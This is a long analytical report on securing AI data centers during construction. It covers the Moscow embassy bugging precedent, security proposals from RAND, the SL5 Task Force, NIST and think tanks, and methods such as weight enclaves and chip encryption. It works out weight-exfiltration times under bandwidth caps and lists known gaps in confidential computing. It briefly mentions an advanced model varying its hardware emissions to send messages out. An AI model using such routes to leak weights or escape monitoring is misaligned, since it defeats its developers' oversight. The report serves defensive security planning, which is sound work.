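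Once the Soviet workers had left, American technicians searched the building around the clock and in silence, often in the dark and cold because it was unfinished and the power kept failing. They found a great deal but couldn't confirm that they had found everything. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary who led an investigation, reported in 1987 that the Americans still didn't understand the technology or the strategy behind it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel* cites experts who expected to need two to five years just to learn whether they could neutralize the devices. Searching also damaged the building, and in *Embassy Moscow* (1990), Hyde described engineers' concern that removing more of the hidden equipment would weaken the structure.

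Repair estimates rose as Congress and two administrations argued. A congressman quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1987) put the cost of removing the devices and meeting security standards at about $90 million. By 1990 the State Department wanted $270 million to demolish the building down to its basement and rebuild. *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing office, found that security accounted for most of that sum and that the other options would cost $222 million to $336 million.

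In December 1991 Vadim Bakatin, who then ran the KGB, handed the US ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans of the bugging system and some of the devices. Strauss thought the gesture sincere but told Bakatin that people would assume he had kept a quarter of them back. The building still could not be trusted, even with plans from the service that had bugged it.

The US government finally kept the lower part of the building and replaced the top. Congress appropriated $240 million, compared with the $65 million budgeted for the whole office building before work stopped, though inflation explains some of the difference. American contractors with Top Secret clearances took the building down to the sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse. They shipped materials from Finland under armed guard. Demolition began in January 1997, and the embassy was ready for use in May 2000, nearly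 15 years after the halt. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the total cost at more than $370 million.

Most of those 15 years were spent searching, arguing and negotiating with Moscow. The demolition and rebuilding took about three years and four months, which is a better guide to what a private owner might face. That is still two and a half times as long as Crusoe took to get its first Abilene building running.

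### From Moscow to Texas

There is no known public case of a foreign service planting anything in an AI data center during construction. The nearest reports are in Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The Harrises told Perrigo they had learned of two attacks. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading US company's AI data center. In the other, attackers targeted a single component and would have shut the facility for months if they had succeeded. The article identifies neither the companies nor the attackers, and it doesn't connect either case to construction work.

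Moscow is also a poor model for a site in Texas. The Soviet government owned the factories, employed the workers and had more than a decade to prepare. At Abilene, established American firms hired and supervised the crews. Two of the main contractors planned roughly one supervisor for every five to seven workers, while the Americans in Moscow had one for every 20 to 40, so an intruder at Abilene would have had less time alone. A foreign intelligence service would need to recruit crew members or compromise a supplier while American agencies were looking for it.

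The off-site casting of the concrete is the most relevant part of the story for AI data centers, because fast AI projects also rely on factory-made modules. Harris and Harris report that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors. They also say that back-door electronics have already been installed in Chinese-made transformers, but their source appears to be a news story from the broadcaster CBN, so that claim needs better support.

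The KGB knew which building its concrete was for, and it learned from American drawings which rooms would be sensitive. A factory that makes a standard transformer may not know where it will be installed, which makes targeted tampering harder. Under the overseas SCIF rules, buyers take advantage of this by picking goods at random and not disclosing what they are for. An AI developer loses this protection when it orders custom modules for a named campus, especially one whose blueprints are in a public permit file.

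A planted device would also have to collect something useful. The Moscow devices were meant to intercept conversations and messages, but an AI hall contains little conversation and a lot of fan noise. Model weights are too big to leak quickly. A hidden transmitter sending one megabit per second would take about three months to send a terabyte, and at one kilobit per second it would take about 250 years. Encryption keys are a more realistic target, because even the slower transmitter could send one in under a second.

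Harris and Harris are more worried than this arithmetic suggests. They think it plausible that some states can already capture weights directly from leaked signals under certain conditions. As an example of what is possible, they describe a demonstration they watched in which an attacker worked out the architecture of a small AI model from its hardware's power use. But an architecture contains far less information than a set of weights, and the rest of their evidence on this point is redacted.

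To sabotage a data center, a doctored part only has to fail at the right moment. Tampering during construction is therefore a more credible route for a state that wants to stop an American training run than for one that wants to copy the model. The sabotage threat is plausible, though unproven, while the threat of stolen weights depends on secret techniques that the public cannot judge.

### What an owner can add later

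Edouard Harris warned in the TIME article that the United States could end up with dozens of data centers that are "essentially stranded assets", because nobody could retrofit them to the necessary level of security. His work with his brother is less absolute. Harris and Harris write that data centers "probably can't be retrofitted" to RAND's SL5 benchmark, and they rule out retrofitting existing ones against signal leakage. But they also report that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the physical attack they found. They ask the government to fund retrofits as well as new buildings, and they expect a national AI project would have to retrofit urgently if it started late.

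These positions are consistent if the warning applies only to the highest security level. One security expert said that reaching SL4 would take at least a year and a half to two years, and that going from SL4 to SL5 would almost certainly require new facilities. An existing campus could therefore become much more secure but still not be secure enough for the most dangerous models.

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* concentrates on measures with long lead times, such as buildings, hardware and trained staff, because companies can't retrofit them "on short notice". The group wants laboratories to be able to activate SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. A data hall can't be rebuilt that quickly, though three years might be enough.

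Much of the dispute is therefore about how much warning owners will get. The Harrises expect the government to recognize the need for a secure project abruptly. If they are right, the protections that builders left out will still be missing when they are needed. If the danger instead grows steadily and companies respond, they can build those protections into the next campus and move their most valuable models there.

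The government's own rules are good evidence that a building doesn't have to be secure from the first day. An agency can turn an old warehouse into a SCIF, using the existing walls or an equally secure substitute. If a converted warehouse can protect the most closely held intelligence, an ordinary commercial data hall can probably be secured after it is built.

The precedent has limits, though. An agency usually converts an empty room before it installs anything secret, while the owner of a running data center would have to work around the servers or shut them down. The government is also this lenient only at home, and its overseas rules call for demolition and a search for hidden devices first. Which precedent applies depends on whether an adversary could have had access to the building or its parts before the conversion, and the owner of a fast-built campus may not know.

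The Moscow case suggests that an owner can't rely on inspecting the finished building. The searchers had the building to themselves and knew there was something to find, but they still couldn't certify it as clean. Hyde recalls that ordinary detection equipment found nothing in the American ambassador's Moscow residence in 1952, before a second search turned up a microphone inside a carved wooden seal. The Americans later removed microphones from their Leningrad consulate that had apparently worked for decades.

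Inspecting an AI data center would be easier in some ways. Its equipment is on racks and skids that people can open or replace, and many modules are identical, so an inspector can compare them. But comparing them won't reveal tampering if the factory altered them all in the same way. The Harrises add that screening hardware on arrival is not enough against a country that controls large parts of the supply chain.

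The table sorts the main measures by when an owner can still add them.

| Measure | Can an owner add it later? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, cameras, locks and alarms | Yes | Very little |
| Vetting and searching staff and visitors | Yes, for people who still come to the site | Builders who have left |
| Protection against the cheapest physical attacks | Usually | Someone has to notice the weakness first |
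| Steel mesh or plywood in the walls | Yes, one hall at a time | Work beside running machines |
| Trusted replacements for suspect equipment | Slowly | Shutdowns and long waits for parts |
| Radio shielding and filtered power for a whole hall | Only with major rebuilding | Layout, pipes, ducts and cables |
| Distance from roads and neighbors | No | The choice of site |
| Secrecy of drawings | No, once they are public | Copies |
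| A record of who did the work and what is inside the walls | No | The crew has closed the walls and gone |

Most of the physical features are in the upper part of the table, where the answer is yes or a qualified yes. The firmest "no" answers concern information. An owner can thicken a wall in 2029, but can't photograph its empty interior as it was in 2026, or monitor the shipment of a transformer that has already been delivered. Without a record, an owner who later becomes suspicious has to either trust the wall or tear it out, although the missing record doesn't itself show that anyone tampered with it.

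The premise is therefore too broad. Owners can add most operating security in time, and with enough notice they can rebuild the most important part of a campus, as the US government did with the top of its embassy. But they can't create the records afterward, and they may not have time to add the shielding.

### Easier ways in

The last premise is the hardest to defend, because a state that wants to steal from or disable an AI company has ways to do it that no construction rule covers.

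A state can attack over a network. Jones (2026), in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, describes a campaign that used compromised internet-connected devices for years against key industries and federal agencies. WilmerHale reports warnings from US agencies that state-backed hackers are gaining access to infrastructure networks now so that they can attack later. Hackers can do this from another continent, without entering the site or recruiting an insider.

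An attacker can also use people who already have access. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two weaknesses in the company's systems. One could give users access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. The researcher said both went unfixed for months. OpenAI told TIME that the claims appeared outdated. If they were accurate at the time, a spy employed by OpenAI could have stolen the model even from a securely built data center.

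Compromised equipment is a third route, and the domestic SCIF rules barely address it. A builder could satisfy every requirement for walls, ducts and citizenship and still install compromised servers. Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the chips for servers' management controllers, which keep running even when the server is off. They offer no evidence that anyone has compromised these chips, but they expect China to try.

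An attacker may not need to break in. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Feldman, 2026) points out that a Chinese company can rent a neighboring server.

The Moscow case also supports this objection. While the KGB was bugging the new embassy, it was getting information from the old one next door in ways that better construction would not have prevented. In 1984 the Americans found transmitters in typewriters that had reached the embassy in an unsecured shipment and had been leaking information for years. In December 1986 a Marine guard, Clayton Lonetree, admitted helping the KGB get classified material.

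One reply is that security doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a company's level of security matters even if it can't withstand the best state hackers. Hyde made a similar case for rebuilding the embassy. He admitted that even the most elaborate precautions couldn't guarantee a building without a single device, but thought they would make devices riskier and more expensive to plant and more likely to be discovered. The Harrises see the realistic aim as forcing attackers to leave enough evidence for the United States to identify them and threaten retaliation.

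This reply shows that construction security has some value, but for a laboratory at or below SL3 with a limited budget, it probably isn't worth more than the alternatives. Fixing a flaw that lets any employee copy the weights is a better use of the next million dollars than having an inspector monitor construction.

A better reply is that attackers move to harder routes as defenders close the easy ones. If a laboratory cuts its most valuable models off from outside networks and watches its staff closely, a foreign intelligence service will have more reason to go through the building and its equipment. The laboratory can make those changes in 2028 or 2029, but its data center will be finished by then. It has to decide about construction security while the easier routes are still open and the spending looks misplaced.

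A state intelligence service may also use several routes at once. Sheymov described a KGB plan to plant devices in overlapping rounds, some in the building's structure, some through later access to the building, and others in furniture and equipment. If an owner protects only the network, the attacker may have prepared another way in.

None of this shows that the SCIF rules in particular are the right standard. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests that a national AI project would probably need more security than most SCIFs have. A former intelligence official told the Harrises that the only guaranteed defense is to control every component from the mine to final installation. No AI developer could meet that standard soon, and the Harrises accept that a project in a race has to balance security against speed.

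A more basic problem with the domestic rules is that their main check on builders is U.S. person status, which keeps out some foreign agents but not Americans recruited by a foreign service, such as Lonetree, who was in the U.S. military. The failures in Moscow were unsupervised factories, weak inspection of materials, too few people watching the work, and drawings that named the sensitive rooms. The overseas SCIF rules deal with most of these directly, and a private owner could copy the relevant parts without a government sponsor.

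The four premises therefore give an owner good reason to track critical equipment from the factory, restrict access to the detailed drawings, and have an independent observer watch and photograph the work before the walls are closed up. The case for seeking full accreditation under the domestic rules is much weaker.

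## What security groups and standards bodies propose

None of the main public proposals for AI data center security spells out all three of those precautions. Most describe how a secure data center should work once it is finished. Where they cover construction, they focus more on equipment than on the people who install it.

### What RAND asked of buildings in 2024

Most of the later proposals build on RAND's study of model weights, which drew on interviews with 31 experts. At SL4, RAND wants a company to keep its weights in a "protected setup" that is physically separate from everything else, which could be one machine or a whole data center. For example, machines that hold the weights shouldn't share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window, or stand near a thin wall with a stranger on the other side. A cloud provider qualifies only if it can give the company at least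 its own room. Guards and electronic systems have to cover every entrance at all times, so that neither one person nor two working together can enter without someone else's approval.

RAND recommended nothing like a SCIF below SL5, and some SL5 work could take years. It therefore advised any company that needs to reach several levels within a few years to start early on the slowest measures from the higher ones. The building is an obvious candidate for this early work.

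The RAND study requires much less of builders. From SL3 upward, a supplier whose staff could access sensitive material must be as secure as the laboratory itself. But a contractor who finishes the data hall before the model weights arrive never has that access, so a laboratory could follow this rule fully without placing any security requirements on its construction crew. RAND also stressed that its levels are a way of assessing security, not a standard, so nobody can formally comply with them.

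### The SL5 Task Force's draft

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force turned RAND's top security level into building requirements. Most of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adds to SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls for federal computer systems. The catalog lacks some of the building requirements the task force wanted, so the group wrote a separate chapter that borrows from ICD 705.

The chapter calls for companies to build to an "applicable subset" of ICD 705 but doesn't list what belongs in it. A company concerned only about theft of its weights and encryption keys would use a different subset from one also concerned about sabotage, theft of its training methods, or an AI model acting against its owner. The task force suspects that SL5 also requires an updated ICD 705 with extra rules for AI data centers.

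The basic layout has Red Zones and Black Zones. A Red Zone is any area that contains a system with a network path to protected information, such as the most capable models. A Black Zone contains no such system, though it can be in the same building. The task force took these terms from SCIF practice.

A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling must form an enclosure without gaps, and pipes, ducts and power lines must pass through without breaking the barrier. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must be shielded and unable to open. People enter through a mantrap, a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.

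The draft is in some ways stricter than the US government's rules for its own domestic facilities. An ordinary US SCIF needs radio shielding only where the TEMPEST authority calls for it, but the draft requires shielding and filtered power for every Red Zone. It also requires soundproofing around the enclosure, though a noisy server hall could probably omit this from the subset of requirements it adopts.

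The machines that process the most sensitive models also go into shielded racks. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, across a wide range of frequencies. The task force worries about both foreign spies and an advanced model that might vary its own hardware's emissions to send messages out. It hasn't settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, or how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that serve more than one Red Zone. The second question matters more for preventing sabotage.

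The chapter has no comparable rules for the builders. It doesn't require a crew of U.S. persons, a construction security plan, or an inspection before workers close the walls. The government standards it cites do contain such rules, and a careful company could include them in its subset, but the chapter includes no instruction to do so.

The draft's vetting rules are demanding, but they are designed for people who work in or visit a finished Red Zone. The task force sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level can enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, needs a continuous escort. An electrician who repairs a power unit in a working Red Zone would therefore be escorted, but the one who installed it before the hall held anything secret probably wouldn't have been.

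The supply-chain rules come closer to covering construction. A main contractor must pass security requirements down to its subcontractors, and the company must investigate suppliers up to five steps away. Components need physical inspection and tests for tampering. The task force wrote these rules with computer hardware in mind, but an owner could apply them to switchgear, or to a project like Abilene, with its 90 subcontractors.

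This standard is version 0.1, and the task force expects to revise it a good deal. The task force thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, among others, but adds that contributors don't necessarily endorse the result. The standard binds only companies that choose to adopt it.

### AI705

The extra rules for AI data centers may already exist. The agenda for NIST's two-day workshop on AI data center security lists a July 23, 2026 talk on "AI705" by Luis Cosio of the task force (NIST, 2026). The talk's full title describes AI705 as an overlay on ICD 705, meaning a set of changes and additions to the government's rules, covering "Nation-State Secure Work Areas and Emanation Protection for Frontier AI Datacenters".

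The task force doesn't appear to have published the text of AI705, so the title is the best public guide to its contents. The title mentions secure work areas and emanation protection, which are both features of a finished building. AI705 could still cover the vetting of construction crews, as ICD 705 does, but nothing in the title suggests it.

The March draft leaves open which parts of ICD 705 an AI company needs and how much shielding is enough, so it isn't specific enough for an owner to hand to an architect. AI705 could settle both questions, and an owner could then use it that way.

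### NIST's draft and the missing half

The federal effort began with the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

NIST published its first response on July 27, 2026, four days after the workshop ended. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), draft SP 800-239, compares AI data centers with the supercomputers that NIST has already studied, to find threats that the older guidance misses. The draft covers the computing environment: how people and programs get access, how administrators manage the machines, and where the data is stored and processed.

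Guo and Tomlinson leave everything else to a "correlative initiative", listing the site perimeter, the building, the controls for power and cooling, and "the supply chain and personnel involved in operations". Read literally, even that list excludes construction workers, who have left by the time operations begin. The omission may only be loose wording in a draft. But builders don't fall under any heading that NIST has announced, so someone will have to add them to the initiative deliberately.

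It's hard to tell how far the initiative has progressed. Tomlinson spoke at the workshop on an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework". NIST assigned one discussion group to facilities, including their construction, and devoted an afternoon session to construction, physical security and industrial controls. An official from ODNI, which issues ICD 705, gave the opening remarks, so the relevant people have at least met. But NIST doesn't seem to have published a draft on the building by early December 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan.

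Tomlinson's center at NIST, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, has since published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) with NSA and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, and doesn't cover how companies build data centers.

SP 800-239 is voluntary for private companies too, but it may not stay voluntary. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that NIST's guidance often ends up in contracts. For instance, federal contractors now have to follow SP 800-53, and some government purchases require NIST's guide to supply-chain risk. If NIST finishes the half that covers buildings, contracts could also require companies to follow a rule about inspecting walls. The comment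 period for the computing half closed on September 25.

### What the think tanks recommend

Of these proposals, FAI's gap analysis would require the least work from builders. FAI recommends that companies start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and write down where an AI cluster needs something different. It gives advice on checkpoints, management networks and the vetting of firmware suppliers. It also identifies leaked signals and industrial controls as gaps that need attention, but it makes no recommendations about construction crews. The analysis assumes a data center with one owner and one tenant. Abilene is a harder case because it involves a chain of companies, and someone has to decide which of them pays for an inspector.

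IAPS defines data center security more broadly, to include decisions made in planning and construction, and it wants a standard that covers them. NIST would lead the work, with help from the Defense Department, the NSA and industry. The first version would record current best practice, and later versions would add protection against the most capable states. This order suits software better than buildings, because an owner who builds to the first version in 2027 may be unable to change the walls when a stricter version is published.

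IAPS separately proposes that the Commerce Department identify which data center components come from China and then discourage companies from buying them, possibly through a rule on technology supply chains. This would do more against tampering before installation than any domestic SCIF rule does. But it wouldn't protect against a recruited worker at an American factory, and IAPS warns that products made outside China can be compromised too.

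The Institute for Progress (IFP) made the boldest of these proposals in early 2025. It called for "Special Compute Zones" for AI clusters of at least five gigawatts, where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, the "builders, operators, and users" of the data centers would have to invest in security against the most sophisticated attackers. IFP's proposal is unusual in including builders.

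The seven standards that IFP lists as a baseline cover software, networks, cryptographic hardware and the handling of sensitive data, but not construction. IFP concedes that they are incomplete and proposes government help to fill some of the gaps. Defense and energy officials would advise on design. Intelligence agencies would track shipments, guard them in transit and screen devices as they arrive, which resembles the secure transport that the SCIF rules require overseas. The government would also screen people with access to sensitive hardware or data, which would include the technicians who install the chips but perhaps not the construction workers.

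IFP's trade depended on the government withholding benefits until companies agreed to its security terms. In July 2025, Trump's permitting order gave developers much of the speed IFP had wanted to offer, without requiring security in return. The government thereby lost some of its leverage over projects on private land. It can still bargain with land and loans, as the Energy Department has done with its land at Oak Ridge.

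*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo's essay for IFP, proposes instead that the government build the most secure data centers itself. Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, would have officials first study whether this is feasible, write detailed construction requirements, and check whether any existing buildings are worth converting. They would then build small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. Full-scale centers would follow, which the government would own and run with private partners, as it does the national laboratories.

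Government ownership would supply the sponsor that formal accreditation requires and make it natural to hire specialized construction firms, as Nevo suggests. For private companies, Nevo's aim is "optionality," which means developing the tools now and deciding later whether anyone must use them. That works for tools such as tested shielding designs, but not for monitoring construction, which has to be done while the walls are being built.

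### Voluntary standard, condition or law

IAPS, IFP and Nevo propose different plans, but all think that companies left alone will spend too little on security, because a theft or an act of sabotage would also harm people outside the company. In Nevo's example, which fits construction especially well, a foreign state plants a back door to use in a war. The back door doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little reason to pay for an inspector who might have found it.

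The main disagreement is over what to do about this. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) reviewed seven sets of security rules from industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then outlined four approaches for AI and weighed their tradeoffs.

| Approach | Who checks | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
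|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law binding developers of high-risk models | Government auditors and inspectors | High | High | High |
| Authorization to sell AI to federal agencies | Third-party assessor | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Third-party auditor | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody in particular | Low | Low | Low |

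These ratings are informed judgments, and they follow the expected pattern in which rules with more force behind them achieve more and cost more. For construction, though, a rule's timing matters as much as its force, and the ratings don't account for timing.

The law scores highest. In the version Mitch and colleagues describe, a developer registers its model, the regulator assigns a risk level, and the developer submits a security plan for approval and inspection. This resembles the SCIF sequence, but it starts with a model trained in an existing building. An inspector who waited for a model to be registered could examine the locks and guards but would arrive too late to see inside the walls.

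Such a law would also apply to the wrong company. All three formal regimes cover AI developers, and OpenAI doesn't own the Abilene campus. A law meant to secure construction would have to apply to whoever orders the building, with a trigger that exists early on, such as the planned size of the power supply.

Authorization for federal use has the same weakness, because a company usually seeks it once the service is ready to sell. Conditions on land, permits or loans apply much earlier, often before anyone signs a building contract. IFP points to the CHIPS Act, under which companies that took public money for semiconductor plants had to show how the plants would protect sensitive processes and research. The government can take the money back if they fail. But a developer that doesn't need government help can ignore such conditions, and neither Colossus nor Abilene is on leased federal land.

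Companies can use a voluntary standard now. Tenants could copy it into their leases if competition for buildings leaves them room to negotiate, and IAPS says owners could use it to prove their security to insurers and investors. But IST, which hosts the SL5 Task Force, thinks that on their current course companies probably won't reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

Congress has begun to consider the stronger options. On July 21, 2026, Senator Mark Warner announced a package of legislative proposals covering AI infrastructure and national security, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Developers who break ground this winter won't wait for the proposals to become law.

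The table below sets the main proposals side by side.

| Proposal | The finished building | Builders and materials | Whom it would bind | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Separate, guarded space at SL4; protection on a par with top intelligence secrets at SL5 | Supply-chain security, little on crews | Nobody | Published as a yardstick |
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Sealed and shielded Red Zones | Rules passed down to subcontractors; no vetting of crews in the facility chapter | Companies that adopt it | Version 0.1 |
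| AI705 | Secure work areas and signal protection | Unknown | Presumably companies that adopt it | Presented in July, apparently unpublished |
| Guo and Tomlinson | Left to a separate initiative | Hardware and software supply chain; the rest left to the initiative | Nobody yet | Draft, comments closed |
| FAI | More attention to leaked signals and industrial controls | Vetting of firmware suppliers | Companies that adopt it | Recommendation |
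| IAPS | A standard in phases | Fewer Chinese components | Federal suppliers and exporters, possibly importers | NIST has begun related work |
| IFP | Government help with design | Guarded shipments, screening of some staff | Firms that accept federal help | Faster permits came without the security terms |
| Nevo | Government-owned SL5 centers | Specialized construction firms | The government and its partners | Recommendation |
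| Mitch and colleagues | Depends on the standard chosen | Depends on the standard chosen | AI developers | Illustrative models |

Conditions on land or loans suit construction-phase security best because they can take effect before contractors sign. But officials, tenants and legislators need written requirements they can put into a lease or a law. Without them, the Energy Department referred to unnamed "existing standards" at Oak Ridge. Completing the part of NIST's work that covers buildings is therefore more urgent than choosing between voluntary and compulsory rules.

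### Can a company accredit itself?

The SCIF rules in *ICS 705-1* apply to the intelligence agencies, so a private company that adopts them has no accrediting official. The SL5 Task Force's draft therefore gives that role to the company's chief security officer or the site security manager.

The site security manager is a poor choice to approve the construction security plan. On a SCIF project, that person writes the plan and the accrediting official decides whether it is good enough. If one person does both, nobody outside the project team has to approve the plan. A chief security officer is less involved in construction but still works for executives who want the data hall to open on time.

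Under the SL5 draft, a company chooses which of the rules to follow and then decides whether it has met them. Two companies could both claim SL5 construction and have built quite different things, so an outsider could learn little from the claim even if their security chiefs were honest. Intelligence agencies arguably assess their own work too, since they accredit rooms for their own use. But an agency's official applies standards that the agency can't rewrite, and a room that falls short needs a waiver.

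Self-accreditation is still useful inside a company because someone has to sign, and it leaves a record that a later investigator can check. It won't reassure a tenant who arrives after the walls are closed, as Anthropic did at Colossus. All three formal regimes that Mitch and colleagues outline use an outside assessor or inspector, and accreditation of a building should too.

A private inspector with the power to refuse would fix the conflict of interest and could confirm that someone photographed every wall, but couldn't find out whether a foreign intelligence service has approached the owner of a cabling firm. Under the task force's draft, staff fill in a private version of the government's background form, and the company can check their answers only against sources that private firms may lawfully use. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges that these checks may not be enough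 against the most capable states.

An independent inspector could certify the construction, and a government office could check the main suppliers and the few workers with the most sensitive tasks. Neither job would need a new regulator. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government give AI developers more access to its vetting programs, even if the industry regulates itself. Extending that access to the developers' construction contractors would be a small further step, provided the developers ask before the contractors are on site.

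## Securing part of a campus instead of all of it

An independent inspector and government checks on key workers are much easier to arrange for one server hall than for a whole campus. If an owner could keep the model weights in one of the 32 halls across Abilene's eight buildings, the strictest rules would cover about 3% of the server space, and crews could build the rest at commercial speed.

An owner can shrink the area it has to trust in three main ways. A weight enclave holds the weights in a small, isolated part of the network and limits how fast data can leave it. Chip encryption makes the weights readable only inside the processors. A separate center for inference (running a trained model) puts the most sensitive uses in a small building of their own. An owner should probably combine these methods, because each leaves gaps that another partly fills.

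### A weight enclave with a narrow exit

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives the fullest description of an enclave. The enclave contains every machine that needs the weights themselves, including those that train the model, run it or study its inner workings. These machines run only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. Researchers and AI agents do their experiments outside the enclave and reach the model through a controlled connection.

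Hardware on that connection caps the rate of outgoing data, so an intruder who takes over the software can't raise the cap. Even a thief who has beaten every other defense can only send a very large file out slowly. The cap also stops the laboratory from sending a copy to another site over the network, so staff have to carry it there on encrypted drives. Guards therefore need to control drives closely, because the cap doesn't prevent someone from carrying one out.

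The enclave shrinks the secure area less than its name suggests, because researchers' workstations connect to the model and so belong in shielded Red Zones too, though not in the enclave's shielded racks. The protected network also can't connect to the internet, so a laboratory would have to serve the public from ordinary halls, using models it considers less dangerous.

### How long a copy takes

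A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has two terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing that number by the outgoing limit gives the time needed to copy out the whole model. NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies* describes servers that can each exchange up to 40 gigabytes a second with storage. At that rate, copying out the whole model would take 50 seconds.

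A thief can also compress the weights before taking them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attackers could shrink them by 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality. The main tests used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so the factor for a frontier model is uncertain. The last column below assumes a factor of 16.

| Outgoing limit | Full copy | Compressed copy |
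|---|---|---|
| None (40 gigabytes a second) | 50 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 19 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 6 months | 12 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 5 years | 4 months |
| 10 kilobits a second | 51 years | 3 years |

Cutting the limit tenfold makes theft ten times slower, but it also leaves a tenth as much capacity for legitimate work. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so one megabit a second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for several hundred AI agents writing at once. A public service that sends out a million tokens a second needs 32 megabits a second, and at that rate a compressed copy of the model could leave in under nine hours. A limit alone can therefore protect a model that a laboratory uses internally, but not one that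 serves the public on a large scale.

A laboratory can get more use out of a small allowance for outgoing data. The SL5 draft suggests removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves, or sending out only experiment plans for weaker models to carry out. More radically, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes that the strongest model answer narrow questions in a few bits while a weaker model outside writes the full text. Text compresses much better than weights do, so compression helps the defender more than the thief.

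The table assumes that the thief uses all the outbound bandwidth, which would block everyone else's work and reveal the theft. A thief using 1% of a limit of one megabit a second would need more than three years to send out even the compressed copy. The SL5 draft doesn't give a figure for the limit. For two terabytes, one megabit a second with good monitoring looks reasonable, while 100 megabits a second gives defenders only a few hours to notice.

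### Encrypting the weights outside the chip

With chip encryption, which the industry calls confidential computing, someone who controls the building, the cables or even the server's main software should see only scrambled data. The laboratory delivers its model encrypted. When a server starts, the hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A key service checks this signed statement, called an attestation. According to NVIDIA, the service releases the decryption key into protected memory only after verifying the hardware.

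This would be most useful to a tenant that arrives after construction. Anthropic can't see inside the finished walls at Colossus, but good chip encryption would give it less reason to worry about what is inside them. SpaceXAI is one of the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

The protection depends heavily on the chip generation. The first Colossus cluster used H100s. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that H100s encrypt traffic between the main processor and the AI chip, but leave the AI chip's memory and the direct links between AI chips unprotected. Blackwell, the next generation, also protects the weights in memory and on those links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

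Rubin, which followed Blackwell and was in production by June 2026, extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 AI chips, 36 main processors and the links between them. NVIDIA advertises that the protected system runs at up to 98% of normal speed. NVIDIA also offers a version in which the laboratory runs and verifies the machines itself and so doesn't have to trust the company that provides them.

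Researchers have found several gaps in the Blackwell generation:

- The SL5 draft objects that Blackwell relies on the main processor to isolate memory and check code. It wants AI chips that can shut out the rest of the server by themselves.
- The draft also warns that an attacker who controls the server could combine permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. A research design called Ascend-CC addresses this by having the chip's own firmware check the order of operations.
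- On Blackwell B300 systems, the server's owner still runs the switches that connect the AI chips. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a tenant can't yet verify the software controlling those switches or the routes they use.
- *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, found that it protects bulk data but not always the control information around it. NVIDIA's proprietary components also make outside analysis difficult.

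The gap that matters most for construction is physical attack. The SL5 draft notes that it is not among the threats commercial designs must stop. Academic work often excludes it too. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a system for verifying facts about AI models, does not cover attackers who tap the memory connections or swap the chips. Today's chips still need a building that keeps such people out, even though chip encryption is meant to make the building matter less.

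Rubin improves the encryption but doesn't clearly solve this problem. In its public description, NVIDIA doesn't claim that the chips resist someone who opens the rack. The protected domain also covers only one rack, and a training run on 100,000 chips would need nearly 1,400 racks. NVIDIA sells networking hardware that encrypts traffic between racks, but the SL5 draft calls for data to stay encrypted until it is inside the AI chip. Manufacturers have to design such features before production begins, so a laboratory that wants them by the end of the decade needs to request them now.

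Laboratories also use several kinds of chip. Anthropic trains and runs its models on hardware from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and Google's chips didn't support confidential computing when *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post by elsiejang1, compared them. Encrypting weights on one kind of chip gains a laboratory little if they are readable on another. Irregular, a security company that promotes confidential computing, presents it as one part of a system for protecting weights.

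### RAND's separate inference center

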